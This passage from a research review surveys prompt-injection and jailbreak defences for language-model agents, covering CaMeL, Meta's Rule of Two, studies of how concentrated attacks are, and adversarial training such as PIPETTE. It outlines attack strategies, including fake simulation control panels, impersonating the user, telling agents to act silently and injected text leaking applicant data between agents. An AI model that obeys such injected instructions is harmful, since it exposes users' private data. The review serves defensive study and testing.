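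The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent notifications, and a third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. An injection in the database could not change what the first agent or the coordinator did. But the summary contained the injected text, and the coordinator included it in its instructions to the notification agent. That agent treated the injected text as part of the request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

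Their solution sends instructions and data separately. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the new method. Nearly all the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may only mean the benchmark's attacks are weak.

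*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* lists further gaps in CaMeL's protection. CaMeL controls actions, so it does not stop an injection from producing a misleading summary. It treats the user's request as trusted, even if the user has pasted malicious text into it. CaMeL's designers also showed that an attacker can sometimes learn private information indirectly, for example by making the program fail under certain conditions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of Python, including its error handling, make information leaks hard to rule out, and recommends a purpose-built language instead.

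### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

How much is lost depends mainly on how well the agent can plan a task before seeing any data. Paying a bill, for example, may only require reading a file and sending the money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. It introduces 60 tasks that all require this and that include useful instructions in outside data, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first.

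The table compares results on AgentDojo and AgentDyn with those on AssetOpsBench, which has professional tasks for teams of agents, and OSWorld, which has everyday computer tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Effect of CaMeL on tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | o3 | 77%, compared with 84% without it |
| AssetOpsBench | Five models | 21.6 percentage points lower on average |
| OSWorld (adapted version) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Keeps 28% of performance with one attempt, or 57% if any of five may succeed |
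| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 0%, compared with 53% without it |

CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens on AgentDojo, and the adapted version used 1.9 times as many on OSWorld. These drawbacks may shrink as models get better at planning. On AssetOpsBench, the loss was only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

On AgentDyn, CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models tested, and no attacks succeeded. The test was somewhat harsh, because Li and colleagues used older models and told the agents not to ask users for confirmation. But they attribute the failure to complete tasks to CaMeL's fixed plans, and even a much better planner would struggle to anticipate every useful instruction on a website it has not seen.

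### Less restrictive designs

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler guideline, which is to give an agent at most two of these abilities in any one session: processing untrusted material, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. An email assistant with all three could read a malicious email, collect the user's private messages and send them to the attacker. Removing any one ability prevents this attack. If a task needs all three, Meta recommends human supervision or another reliable check.

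Meta acknowledges that people may approve actions without thinking and that less serious harms, such as misinformation in the agent's answer, remain possible. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security calls the rule a helpful heuristic but says some attacks work with only two of the abilities.

Other designs let the agent change its plan but limit its tools. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) used the core of an operating system to control which functions an agent could call. This reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 46–49% to 6–7%. The attacks that still succeeded presumably used functions the agent was allowed to call. Fogel warns that lists of approved commands have even made some attacks easier, because the agent already had permission to run what the attacker needed.

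*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports a small test of Progent, a system that sets rules for each tool and updates them as the agent works. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to fool it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. However, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%. The test used one small model and one hand-written adaptive attack, and the company that ran it builds similar tools.

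*INFUSE* (2026) found much less benefit when it applied Progent and a simplified form of CaMeL to agents that run commands on a computer. Neither clearly reduced attack success, and Progent lowered the number of completed tasks by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. These results do not apply to the full version of CaMeL, but they suggest that restrictions that work well with a few narrowly defined tools may not suit agents with more general ones.

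### Where restrictions do not help

These designs do little to stop jailbreaks. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The harmful result is also often just text, so there may be no action to block. Chatbot developers still have to rely mainly on training and detectors.

The same is largely true of agents for open-ended tasks, which need to respond to what they find. Li and colleagues considered adversarial training the most practical of the defences they tested on AgentDyn. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, completed 53% of tasks under attack, while 9% of attacks succeeded. But those attacks all used one standard template. In the 2025 test of twelve defences, adaptive attacks on the same model succeeded 96% of the time.

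## How concentrated attacks are, and how the answer depends on the counting

The argument for blocking common strategies starts from the premise that a few strategies account for most attacks. Researchers have tested this on attacks from web pages, competitions, a classroom and automated attackers, and found anything from extreme concentration to very little. Much of the difference comes from what they counted and how they collected their data.

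### Injections on public web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for concentration in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched for injections in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly a website). They also used Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan the internet for connected machines.

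A program searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and found 31,206 matches. Two reviewers checked the matches, and about half were false alarms, such as tutorials that discuss prompt injection. The other 15,387 were injections, on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Injections are still rare on the web, appearing on about eight in every million pages in Common Crawl.

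The researchers then grouped injections that shared most of their words, treating numbers and random strings as blanks. This produced 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of the injections. The most frequent template, which asks for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times, or in 23% of the injections. The 144 templates that appeared only once make up 40% of the templates but less than 1% of the injections. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that defences can have an "outsized impact" by targeting the common templates.

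They also tested whether the injections work. They took 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, giving each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models obeyed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models (up to 8 billion parameters) that read the pages as plain text, which removes clues that the page's owner had hidden the injection from human visitors. The two closed models obeyed in 5 of 800 trials.

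These rates may understate the danger. When the models received the server's raw response, about a quarter of the trials ended in an error because the text was too long, which doesn't show that the models resisted the attack. Summarising a page is also a much simpler task than most agents perform.

Still, the injections on the web seem weak. If the common ones are weak, blocking them would prevent few successful attacks. The trials can't show whether they are, because every distinct injection was given equal weight, so common templates were not compared with rare ones.

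### What a search for known phrases misses

Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases taken from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, and for variations they generated from those phrases. The search could only find injections that contained one of these phrases or variations, so they describe their counts as a lower bound. An injection in another language, inside an image or without an explicit command would probably not match, however common it was.

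The same limitation affects the concentration figure. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections tell the model to drop its task and do something else. But they searched for exactly such orders, so they were unlikely to find much else. In the prize competition described below, only about 18% of attempts explicitly told the agent to override its rules. The two categories are not identical, but the difference suggests that people trying hard to succeed often use other methods. The 144 templates that appeared once also suggest many others went unseen.

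Industry reports offer some evidence about what the search missed. Khodayari and colleagues cite a 2026 report in which the security firm Palo Alto Networks describes obfuscated and dynamically generated injections in its internet traffic data. They also cite a Google analysis of Common Crawl, which found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither report estimates how common injections are on the web. Reports of individual cases can confirm that attackers use a technique, but measuring its share of attacks requires a count of all attacks, including unfamiliar ones.

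### Counting copies or counting websites

The 95% figure counts every copy of an injection, and one website can produce hundreds of copies. The table shows six of the ten templates that appeared on the most pages.

| What the template asks the model to do | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Return random numbers | 3,504 | 373 |
| Tell a story about a given topic | 1,463 | 2 |
| Send the user to another website | 1,262 | 1 |
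| Stop with an error | 1,181 | 5 |
| Repeat a fixed text indefinitely | 1,023 | 1,018 |
| Write an editorial about a given topic | 998 | 12 |

Eight of the ten most common templates account for 44% of all injections but appeared on at most 38 hosts combined. If the owners of those few sites changed their pages, the list of common templates would look quite different. A filter for these eight templates would give an agent almost no protection unless it visited those sites.

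A different template is the most common when hosts are counted instead of copies. The instruction to repeat a fixed text appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, about half, but makes up only 7% of injections. Almost all of its copies seem to be in a single type of HTTP header, technical information that a server sends with a page. This would be consistent with many site owners copying the same configuration, though Khodayari and colleagues do not identify the template's origin.

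The prominence of this template also depends on where the researchers looked. Common Crawl yielded injections on only 285 hosts, so at least 733 of the template's 1,018 hosts must have come from Censys and Shodan. These services helped find more examples, but the researchers use only Common Crawl to estimate how common injections are.

Which count is better depends on the purpose. Counting copies is more useful for estimating how often a crawler will meet an injection. Counting hosts gives a better idea of how many people independently chose to use one, though it can undercount them when many people post on one platform. For example, a job site may be a single host where hundreds of employers each add their own text.

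### Injections that protect a website

Many of these injections come from people who want to keep AI systems away. Khodayari and colleagues labelled 4,093 injections as attempts to protect data, for instance by forbidding AI developers to train on a page. They labelled 3,096 as attempts to expose bots, such as a line in a job advertisement that asks AI applicants to identify themselves. The largest category is attempts to disrupt AI systems, with 8,894 injections. These numbers overlap because one injection can have several labels. For example, an order to return random numbers can also be part of a notice against scraping.

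In Common Crawl, 81% of the injections came from the site's operator, and less than 2% from visitors posting comments. The operators' injections count as prompt injections because they work against the wishes of whoever runs the agent. But an agent that reveals that it is a bot usually does its user much less harm than one that leaks the user's passwords.

Attempts at serious harm were much rarer. Of the injections found, 157 tried to make an agent run commands, often destructive ones, and only 13 tried to extract secrets or hidden instructions. About 770 injections fell outside the 54 common templates, so a defence could block all 54 templates and still miss all 13 extraction attempts. The study therefore supports the first premise for injections in general, but provides little evidence on whether the dangerous ones are concentrated.

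### Attacks written for prizes

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gray Swan competition that paid people for successful attacks. Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios included assistants that read email and agents that write code. In most of them, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of this. Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts (3.2%), with rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

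The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. The organisers also asked for detectors to be switched off. The results are therefore better evidence of what skilled attackers can invent than of the attacks that deployed agents face.

To classify the attacks, Dziemian and colleagues had a language model describe the strategies in each submission, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. They grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters and then reduced the clusters to 27 strategies. The final number depends on how much detail they chose to keep. With finer distinctions, they could have reported several hundred strategies from the same attacks.

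The average attempt combined four of the 27 strategies. About 51% of attempts gave a supposedly valid reason for the harmful action, 44% told the agent to act silently, and 41% impersonated the user or someone in authority. The 44% figure partly reflects the rules, which rewarded concealment.

These shares do not fit well into the formula for the overall success rate, because the formula assumes that each attempt uses one strategy, while these attempts often combine several. If a developer trained a model to ignore false justifications, about half of the attempts would lose one of their roughly four strategies, but some would still succeed with the rest. Blocking a strategy found in 51% of attempts could therefore stop far fewer than 51% of successful attacks.

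### How often participants reused a template

Dziemian and colleagues also looked for groups of nearly identical successful attacks that spanned at least three scenarios, and found five. The largest contained 63 attacks that told the agent it was in a simulation and presented a fake control panel. With only small changes, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

It is unclear what share of successes this represents, because Dziemian and colleagues describe the set they searched in two ways. They say that they compared "all successful attacks", which would mean 8,648, but also that they searched the benchmark, a selection of 2,679 successes. The 63 attacks make up 0.7% of the first total and 2.4% of the second. All five groups together contain 117 attacks, which is 1.4% of the first total and 4.4% of the second. Either way, repetition is far lower than on the web,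 where one template accounts for 23% of injections.

Part of this contrast comes from how each study counted attacks. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact repeats of an attack on the same model and scenario, while the web study counted every copy. The benchmark also includes at most nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which limits how often a very successful template can appear. And the five groups exclude near-copies that worked in only one or two scenarios. The competition gives reasonable evidence that few templates work almost everywhere, but weaker evidence that participants seldom reused their own attacks.

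Activity was much more concentrated by participant than by template. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of activity, and one person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group. Three others each wrote all of another group. Blocking one person's template may not help for long if that person is skilled enough to write another.

### Attacks that beat strong models

The most common successful attacks were also mostly against weak models. Dziemian and colleagues reran the 2,679 benchmark attacks on all 13 models and two others. Only 44 of these attacks had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how well attacks that succeeded against one model worked on the others.

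| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not a transfer | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat a robust model usually work on vulnerable ones, but the reverse is rare. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier Gray Swan competition with 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, reports the same pattern. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler tricks.

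This creates a problem for a developer who collects successful attacks and starts with the most common. If the collection covers many models, a robust model will already resist most of the attacks in it. Attacks that beat Qwen would be of little use to the developer of Claude Opus 4.5, but the 44 that beat Opus could help Qwen's developer a lot.

The exact transfer rates are uncertain. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which would make attacks look more transferable. The researchers also ran each attack only once per model, and many failed when repeated on the model where they had originally succeeded. But these problems would not easily explain why transfer is so much more common in one direction.

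Some evidence suggests that strategies last longer than individual templates. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* lists text that imitates the model's own reasoning among the common strategies of spring 2025. This strategy had the highest success rate of all 27 strategies in the later competition, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had helped sponsor the first competition and had models in both. This supports the idea that defenders can learn from past attacks, but also shows that a strategy can stay effective after it becomes well known.

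### Common strategies and successful strategies

In the later competition, imitating the model's reasoning had the highest success rate, 4.3%, but only 5% of attempts used it. The most common strategy, giving a false justification, succeeded 3.5% of the time. Of the 27 strategies, 24 had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. Most attempts used several strategies at once, so these rates are averages over heavily overlapping sets of attacks and may understate the differences between strategies.

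In a smaller study of jailbreaks, the common strategies also differed from the successful ones. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained mainly on Italian and English. The students had nine kinds of goals, including eliciting biased statements, harmful advice and a secret word. Of their 1,364 conversations, 185 succeeded. The researchers sorted the techniques into seven families, and a conversation could belong to several.

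| Family | Share of conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Overloading or distracting the model | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Claiming special privileges | 7.3% | 11.0% |

Data poisoning here means corrupting the conversation, for example by inserting false facts or gradually making requests more harmful. It was the most successful attack family, but its lead is too small to mean much, because four fewer successes out of 198 conversations would have tied it with impersonation and fiction.

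Students could also try attack strings that other researchers had found automatically, a category outside the seven families. These did better, succeeding in 12 of 51 conversations (23.5%). They were used in less than 4% of conversations, so here a rare method does seem to have worked unusually well, although the sample is small.

Success rates differ more when attacks are sorted into more detailed categories. Attacks in the conflicting-goals family succeeded 11.9% of the time, but one technique in that family, dictating how the model's answer should begin, succeeded 31.1% of the time. A defender who ranked only the seven families would give this technique low priority. One unusually easy task, on which 48% of attacks succeeded, distorts some of these comparisons.

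But how often attackers use a strategy also matters when deciding which to defend against first. Impersonation and fiction appeared in 105 of the 185 successful conversations (57%) because the students used it so often, while data poisoning appeared in 34 (18%). For this group of attackers, it would therefore have been sensible to start with the most common family, even though another had a higher success rate. This may not hold elsewhere, since students who share a course and attack one small model may well think of similar approaches.

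### The effective number of strategies

Statements such as "54 templates cover 95%" depend on an arbitrary cutoff. Entropy avoids this by using the whole distribution. If a share pᵢ of attacks uses strategy i, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

The effective number of strategies, 2^H, is the number of equally common strategies that would have the same entropy H. With four strategies that each account for 25% of attacks, H is 2 and the effective number is 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% and the others for 1% each, H is about 0.24 and the effective number is about 1.2.

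The table gives the effective numbers calculated from the published counts. Where an attack has several labels, the calculation uses each label's share of all labels. The web study does not list the size of every template, but the counts for the ten largest templates and the 95% figure set an upper limit.

| Attacks | Categories | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues, by template | 363 | At most about 28 |
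| Khodayari and colleagues, by technique | 8 | 3.9 |
| Dziemian and colleagues, by strategy | 27 | 17.6 |
| Giarrusso and colleagues, by family | 7 | 5.7 |

The first two rows describe the same 15,387 injections. A filter that matches wording would have to handle the equivalent of up to 28 templates, while a defence that recognises techniques would have to handle the equivalent of about four. This is a good reason to prefer defences that generalise beyond wording, if developers can build them.

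Comparisons between the studies are less reliable because the effective number can never exceed the number of categories. The Italian jailbreaks could not have scored above 7, however varied they were. Even so, the competition attacks were clearly spread widely over their 27 strategies. A defender who blocked the three or four most common strategies would leave many others available to attackers.

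The effective number also does not measure how often each strategy succeeds or how much damage it does. A very low value could mean that attackers have found one excellent strategy, or that they keep copying a poor one.

### How the defender affects concentration

An experiment with automated attackers suggests that how concentrated attacks are depends partly on the defender. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained models to rewrite requests so that another model would respond badly, for instance by giving harmful answers. In one version, the attacker trained against a fixed defender. In the other, called Self-RedTeam, a single model played both roles and learned to resist attacks as it found them.

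Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker with the fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, and they report its effective number of strategies as 1.9. They do not explain the calculation alongside this figure, but 2^H would also give 1.9 if the other 13.7% of attacks were spread evenly over about six tactics. With Self-RedTeam, the effective number was 4.6 and no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks.

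The first attacker probably stuck to one tactic because it had little reason to explore. Once a tactic reliably beat the fixed defender, repeating it earned the same reward. This attacker kept producing requests about disinformation campaigns, even when it was rewriting requests about other subjects. Only about 60% of its rewrites preserved the harmful or harmless intent of the original. A developer who trained a model on these attacks would mostly teach it to resist one tactic.

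Human attackers have other motives and can borrow ideas from each other, so the numbers may not apply to them. But the experiment shows that attackers can use a narrow range of attacks even when others would also work. The first attacker used one tactic almost every time, while an attacker trained in the same way against a changing defender found several. The web injections may be repetitive for a similar reason, since most of the people who wrote them have probably never had to get past a defence that blocked their first attempt.

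## Whether training on known strategies protects against unseen ones

Even if most attacks use a few strategies, training against those strategies helps much more if it also protects against other attacks. In experiments, this training protects well against new versions of known strategies. It protects less well against new strategies, and how well seems to depend on how varied the training attacks were.

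### New versions of a known strategy

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers watch for successful jailbreaks and update their defences after seeing only a few. At the time, researchers were breaking some new defences within hours of release. The study tested five defences against six jailbreak strategies, showing each defence a few successful examples. A language model then wrote 1,000 similar jailbreaks for each strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. The most effective defence used these texts, along with harmless requests, to train a detector that checks what the user types.

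Given one example of each strategy, this detector cut the success rate per attempt more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kind. It cut the rate more than 15-fold on altered versions of the strategies, such as one that hid the request in Morse code when the examples had used other codes. The detector blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before.

Most of the benefit came from the extra jailbreaks. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the detector trained only on the original examples, and 1.3% of the time when it trained on all the generated ones. A filter that looked for text patterns also worked well on familiar versions, but it lost much more of its effect on altered ones than the detector did. This supports the view that learned detectors generalise better than lists of phrases.

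In the main tests, the detector had seen an example of each of the six strategies, even though Peng and colleagues call the altered attacks "out-of-distribution". Some of the alterations were familiar too. For example, the altered version of one strategy misspelled sensitive words and inserted random characters, which another strategy in the training examples also did. The 15-fold reduction is therefore good evidence of transfer to new versions of known strategies, but it does not show how the detector would handle a strategy it had not seen.

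Later work has automated this cycle. *DARWIN* (2026) repeatedly retrains a detector on jailbreaks from an attacker that keeps changing its methods. The detector caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks, more than any detector it was compared with. But benchmarks usually contain fixed examples, so this result may not hold against attackers who adapt to the detector.

*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) comes closer to testing new strategies. It trains a model to recognise the basic operations that jailbreaks combine, using two or three jailbreak methods at a time. The model also resisted four types of jailbreak built from other operations, but it did better when the training methods were related to the new ones. Training on common strategies may therefore give some protection against similar ones and less against attacks that work differently.

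### A larger set of attacks and a weaker defence

He et al. found that collecting more attacks does not necessarily lead to a better defence. They compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each trains a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it when an agent carries out the attacker's task. Both attacked the same small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks.

PISmith seemed far more useful. It broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. He et al. then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark. The tests used three attack methods absent from training: a static attack that imitates the formatting of chat messages, and two iterative attacks.

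They judged each copy by the attack that worked best against it. That attack succeeded on 47.5% of tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, compared with 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. They also tested another model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a second form of adversarial training. In the table, "rewarded" means the model was rewarded for completing only the user's task, and "copying" means it was trained to copy its own actions on clean data. The bottom row shows results for an attacker that He and colleagues designed to find more varied strategies.

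| Source of training attacks | Qwen3-4B, rewarded | Qwen3-4B, copying | Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded | Llama 3.1 8B, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 27.5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 47.5% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| He and colleagues' attacker | 20.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's data gave a weaker defence than RL-Hammer's in three of the four setups. The exception was Qwen3-4B trained by copying, where attacks succeeded on 12.5% of tasks with PISmith's data and 15.0% with RL-Hammer's.

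These percentages come from only 40 tasks. The largest gap is 19 tasks against 11, and the other three gaps, including the exception, are only one or two tasks. If two models were equally vulnerable and their results were independent, a gap of eight or more tasks would appear by chance about one time in 15. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the success rates are probably higher than they would be on typical tasks.

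The Llama results are also little help in judging the effect of size, because the two Llama collections were nearly the same size, with 1,783 and 1,671 injections. Overall, the experiment is reasonable evidence that a much larger collection can fail to improve a defence, but weak evidence that larger collections tend to make defences worse.

### Why the extra attacks may have added little

He and colleagues suspect that both tools kept reusing a few strategies. Repeating a reliable strategy keeps earning the reward, so training did little to push either tool toward new ones. Much the same was true of the attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender.

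Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in text. RL-Hammer's model could therefore satisfy this measure by changing its wording while keeping the same strategy. PISmith rewards less predictable wording, but reduces this reward once its attacks succeed often enough. PISmith's 7,132 injections may therefore be a few strategies applied to different tasks.

*PISmith* (2026) reports that training its attack tool on more varied data made the attacks more successful. More varied data doesn't necessarily lead to new strategies, because an attacker can learn to apply the same strategy to a wider range of tasks.

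### How a strategy dictionary works

To test their explanation, He and colleagues needed a way to compare strategies while ignoring wording. They adapted a method from research on jailbreaks:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and explains how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An injection that combines several strategies can get several explanations.
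2. Another model converts each explanation into a vector, or list of numbers. Explanations with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. A program looks for a small set of shared components that it can combine to approximate all of these vectors. This set is the strategy dictionary.

The program finds the dictionary by minimising

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

Each column of X is the vector for one explanation, and each column of D is a component. Γ records how much of each component goes into each explanation. The first term is large if the combinations approximate the explanations badly. The second term adds up the absolute values of the amounts in Γ, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger α makes each explanation use fewer components. The program also limits the length of each component, because it could otherwise shrink the second term by making the components longer and the amounts smaller.

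For example, an injection might falsely report that the user's task is finished and then present the attacker's task as an item on a to-do list. The program might represent this injection as 0.8 of a "false report" component plus 0.6 of a "to-do list" component, so it would not need a separate component for the combination.

The dictionary also gives a way to check whether a new attack uses a known strategy. The program expresses the new attack in terms of the existing components, and a language model rates from 1 to 5 how completely the most relevant components explain it. He and colleagues rescale this rating to run from 0 to 1 and call it the explainability score. A reworded version of a known strategy should score close to 1, and a new strategy close to 0.

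This score measured how well each tool's collection of injections accounted for the static attack that imitates chat formatting. As RL-Hammer collected more injections, its score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stayed flat or drifted downwards after the first 50 of its 250 training steps. By this measure, most of the later injections did little to prepare the model for the unseen attack.

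The score relies on the language model's ratings, which nobody has checked against human judgements, and this comparison used only one kind of unseen attack. He and colleagues say they have not shown that poor coverage of strategies is the only reason for the weaker defences.

### Rewarding attacks that use new strategies

He and colleagues' own system, PIPETTE, uses the dictionary to guide the attacker. In addition to the usual reward for success, each injection earns

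coverage reward = success × (1 − explainability score)

where success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A successful attack with a score of 0.9 earns only 0.1, while one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. Failed attacks earn nothing, so the attacker cannot profit from writing strange text that doesn't work.

PIPETTE regularly rebuilds the dictionary to include new strategies, since the attacker could otherwise find one new strategy and keep earning the reward for it indefinitely. It also keeps records of the old ones, so the attacker earns little by returning to an earlier strategy. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used a similar reward a few months earlier.

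With this reward, the explainability score on the unseen chat-format attack reached about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama. Training on the new collection also gave the lowest attack success rates in all four setups (bottom row of the table). The Qwen3-4B collection was the largest of the three, with 8,299 injections, but it was only 16% larger than PISmith's. That difference probably doesn't explain why the attack success rate was 20.0% rather than 47.5% with the same form of training.

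However, PIPETTE seems to work by finding more strategies in advance, so that less of any later attack is new. The high explainability scores mean that its training set already covered much of what the supposedly unseen attack does. This is therefore not a case of training on a few strategies and gaining protection against all the others.

If developers collect attacks for training in proportion to how often people use them, they will mostly get copies of the common ones. They would probably do better to keep a moderate number of examples of each common strategy and spend the rest of their effort on finding other strategies.

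### How well PIPETTE-trained agents resist attacks

The full version of PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the data it has read contains instructions and whether the planned action serves the user's request. It also scores each token the agent writes by comparing how likely the token is when the agent is given a note to ignore the injection and when it is given a note to obey. Tokens that are more likely with the first note get extra credit. Unlike a single reward for the whole task, this lets the agent learn which part of a response went wrong.

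The table shows the share of the 40 tasks on which the stronger of the two iterative attacks succeeded. The comparison defences are Meta SecAlign for Llama and SecOPD, another trained defence, for Qwen.

| Model | Before PIPETTE | Comparison defence | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | None | 10.0% |

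The other iterative attack succeeded on 0% to 5% of tasks with PIPETTE. The highest success rate for either attack was 10%, or four of the 40 tasks.

PIPETTE had little effect on ordinary work. When there was no attack, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed rose from 61.9% to 64.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 40.2% to 41.2% for Llama, and fell by about one percentage point for each of the two larger models. When Qwen3.6-27B was under attack, the share of user tasks it completed fell more, from 97.5% to between 87.5% and 90%.

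These are strong results for a trained defence, but the attackers were limited. The model that wrote the injections had only 4 billion parameters, and its instructions contained nothing about how PIPETTE works. He and colleagues acknowledge that attackers with more resources might succeed more often. They also trained each agent only once and did not search again for weaknesses that appear only after training.

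### A mathematical bound for unforeseen attacks

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) studies the same problem mathematically for image classifiers. It proves a limit on how much worse a model can do against an unseen attack than against the attack it was trained on.

For an input x, let S(x) be the set of altered versions the training attack can produce. Let T(x) be a larger set that contains S(x) and the versions only the unseen attack can produce. The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. L_S is the average loss when the attacker always picks the version in S(x) with the highest loss, and L_T is the same average for T(x).

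The model has two parts. The first part, h, turns the input into features, which are the numbers the model uses to represent it. The second part turns those features into an answer. The variation V(h, T) is the largest distance between the features of any two versions in T(x), averaged over inputs. The bound is

L_T ≤ L_S + ρσV(h, T)

Here σ limits how much the answer can change when the features change by one unit, and ρ limits how much the loss can change when the answer changes by one unit.

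For the proof, note that T(x) includes everything in S(x), so the worst version in S(x) and the worst version in T(x) both belong to T(x). The distance between their features therefore can't exceed the largest such distance within T(x). Multiplying that largest distance by σ and ρ gives the largest possible difference in loss.

Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, L_S is 0.10 and ρσ is 2. If the variation is 0.03, the loss under the unseen attack is at most 0.16, which is a useful guarantee. If the variation is 5, the bound is 10.1, which is no help because the loss cannot exceed 1.

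The bound can be loose even when the unseen attack adds almost nothing to the loss, because V(h, T) includes all the variation that the training attack already causes.

A developer also can't calculate V(h, T) without knowing what the unseen attack can do. Dai and colleagues therefore look for an expansion function, which uses the variation under the training attack to put an upper limit on the variation under the unseen attack. They prove that such a function exists for certain simple linear models and attacks, but could not establish this for neural networks in general, although measurements on one network were consistent with it.

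An expansion function does not always exist. For example, if a model trains only on unaltered inputs, the training variation is zero, but the variation under attack could be any size. Similarly, a language model could represent every role-play prompt in nearly the same way and still react very differently to a request in code. An attacker can also write almost any text, so T(x) has no limit unless the researcher chooses one.

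Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be quite loose and may predict losses poorly. Their experiments show more clearly how unevenly robustness can transfer to other attacks. A classifier they trained to resist small pixel changes labelled 47.5% of images correctly under that attack. Accuracy stayed at 47.5% when the attacker could choose between changing pixels and recolouring the image, but fell to 4.4% when the choice was between changing pixels and slightly warping the image.

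Training the classifier to keep its features steady raised this last figure to 18.6%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. The improvement suggests that a defence can protect against unseen attacks that disturb the same features as known ones. Whether this could work for language models depends on how similar the effects of different attack strategies are inside the model.

### Evidence that jailbreaks share a mechanism

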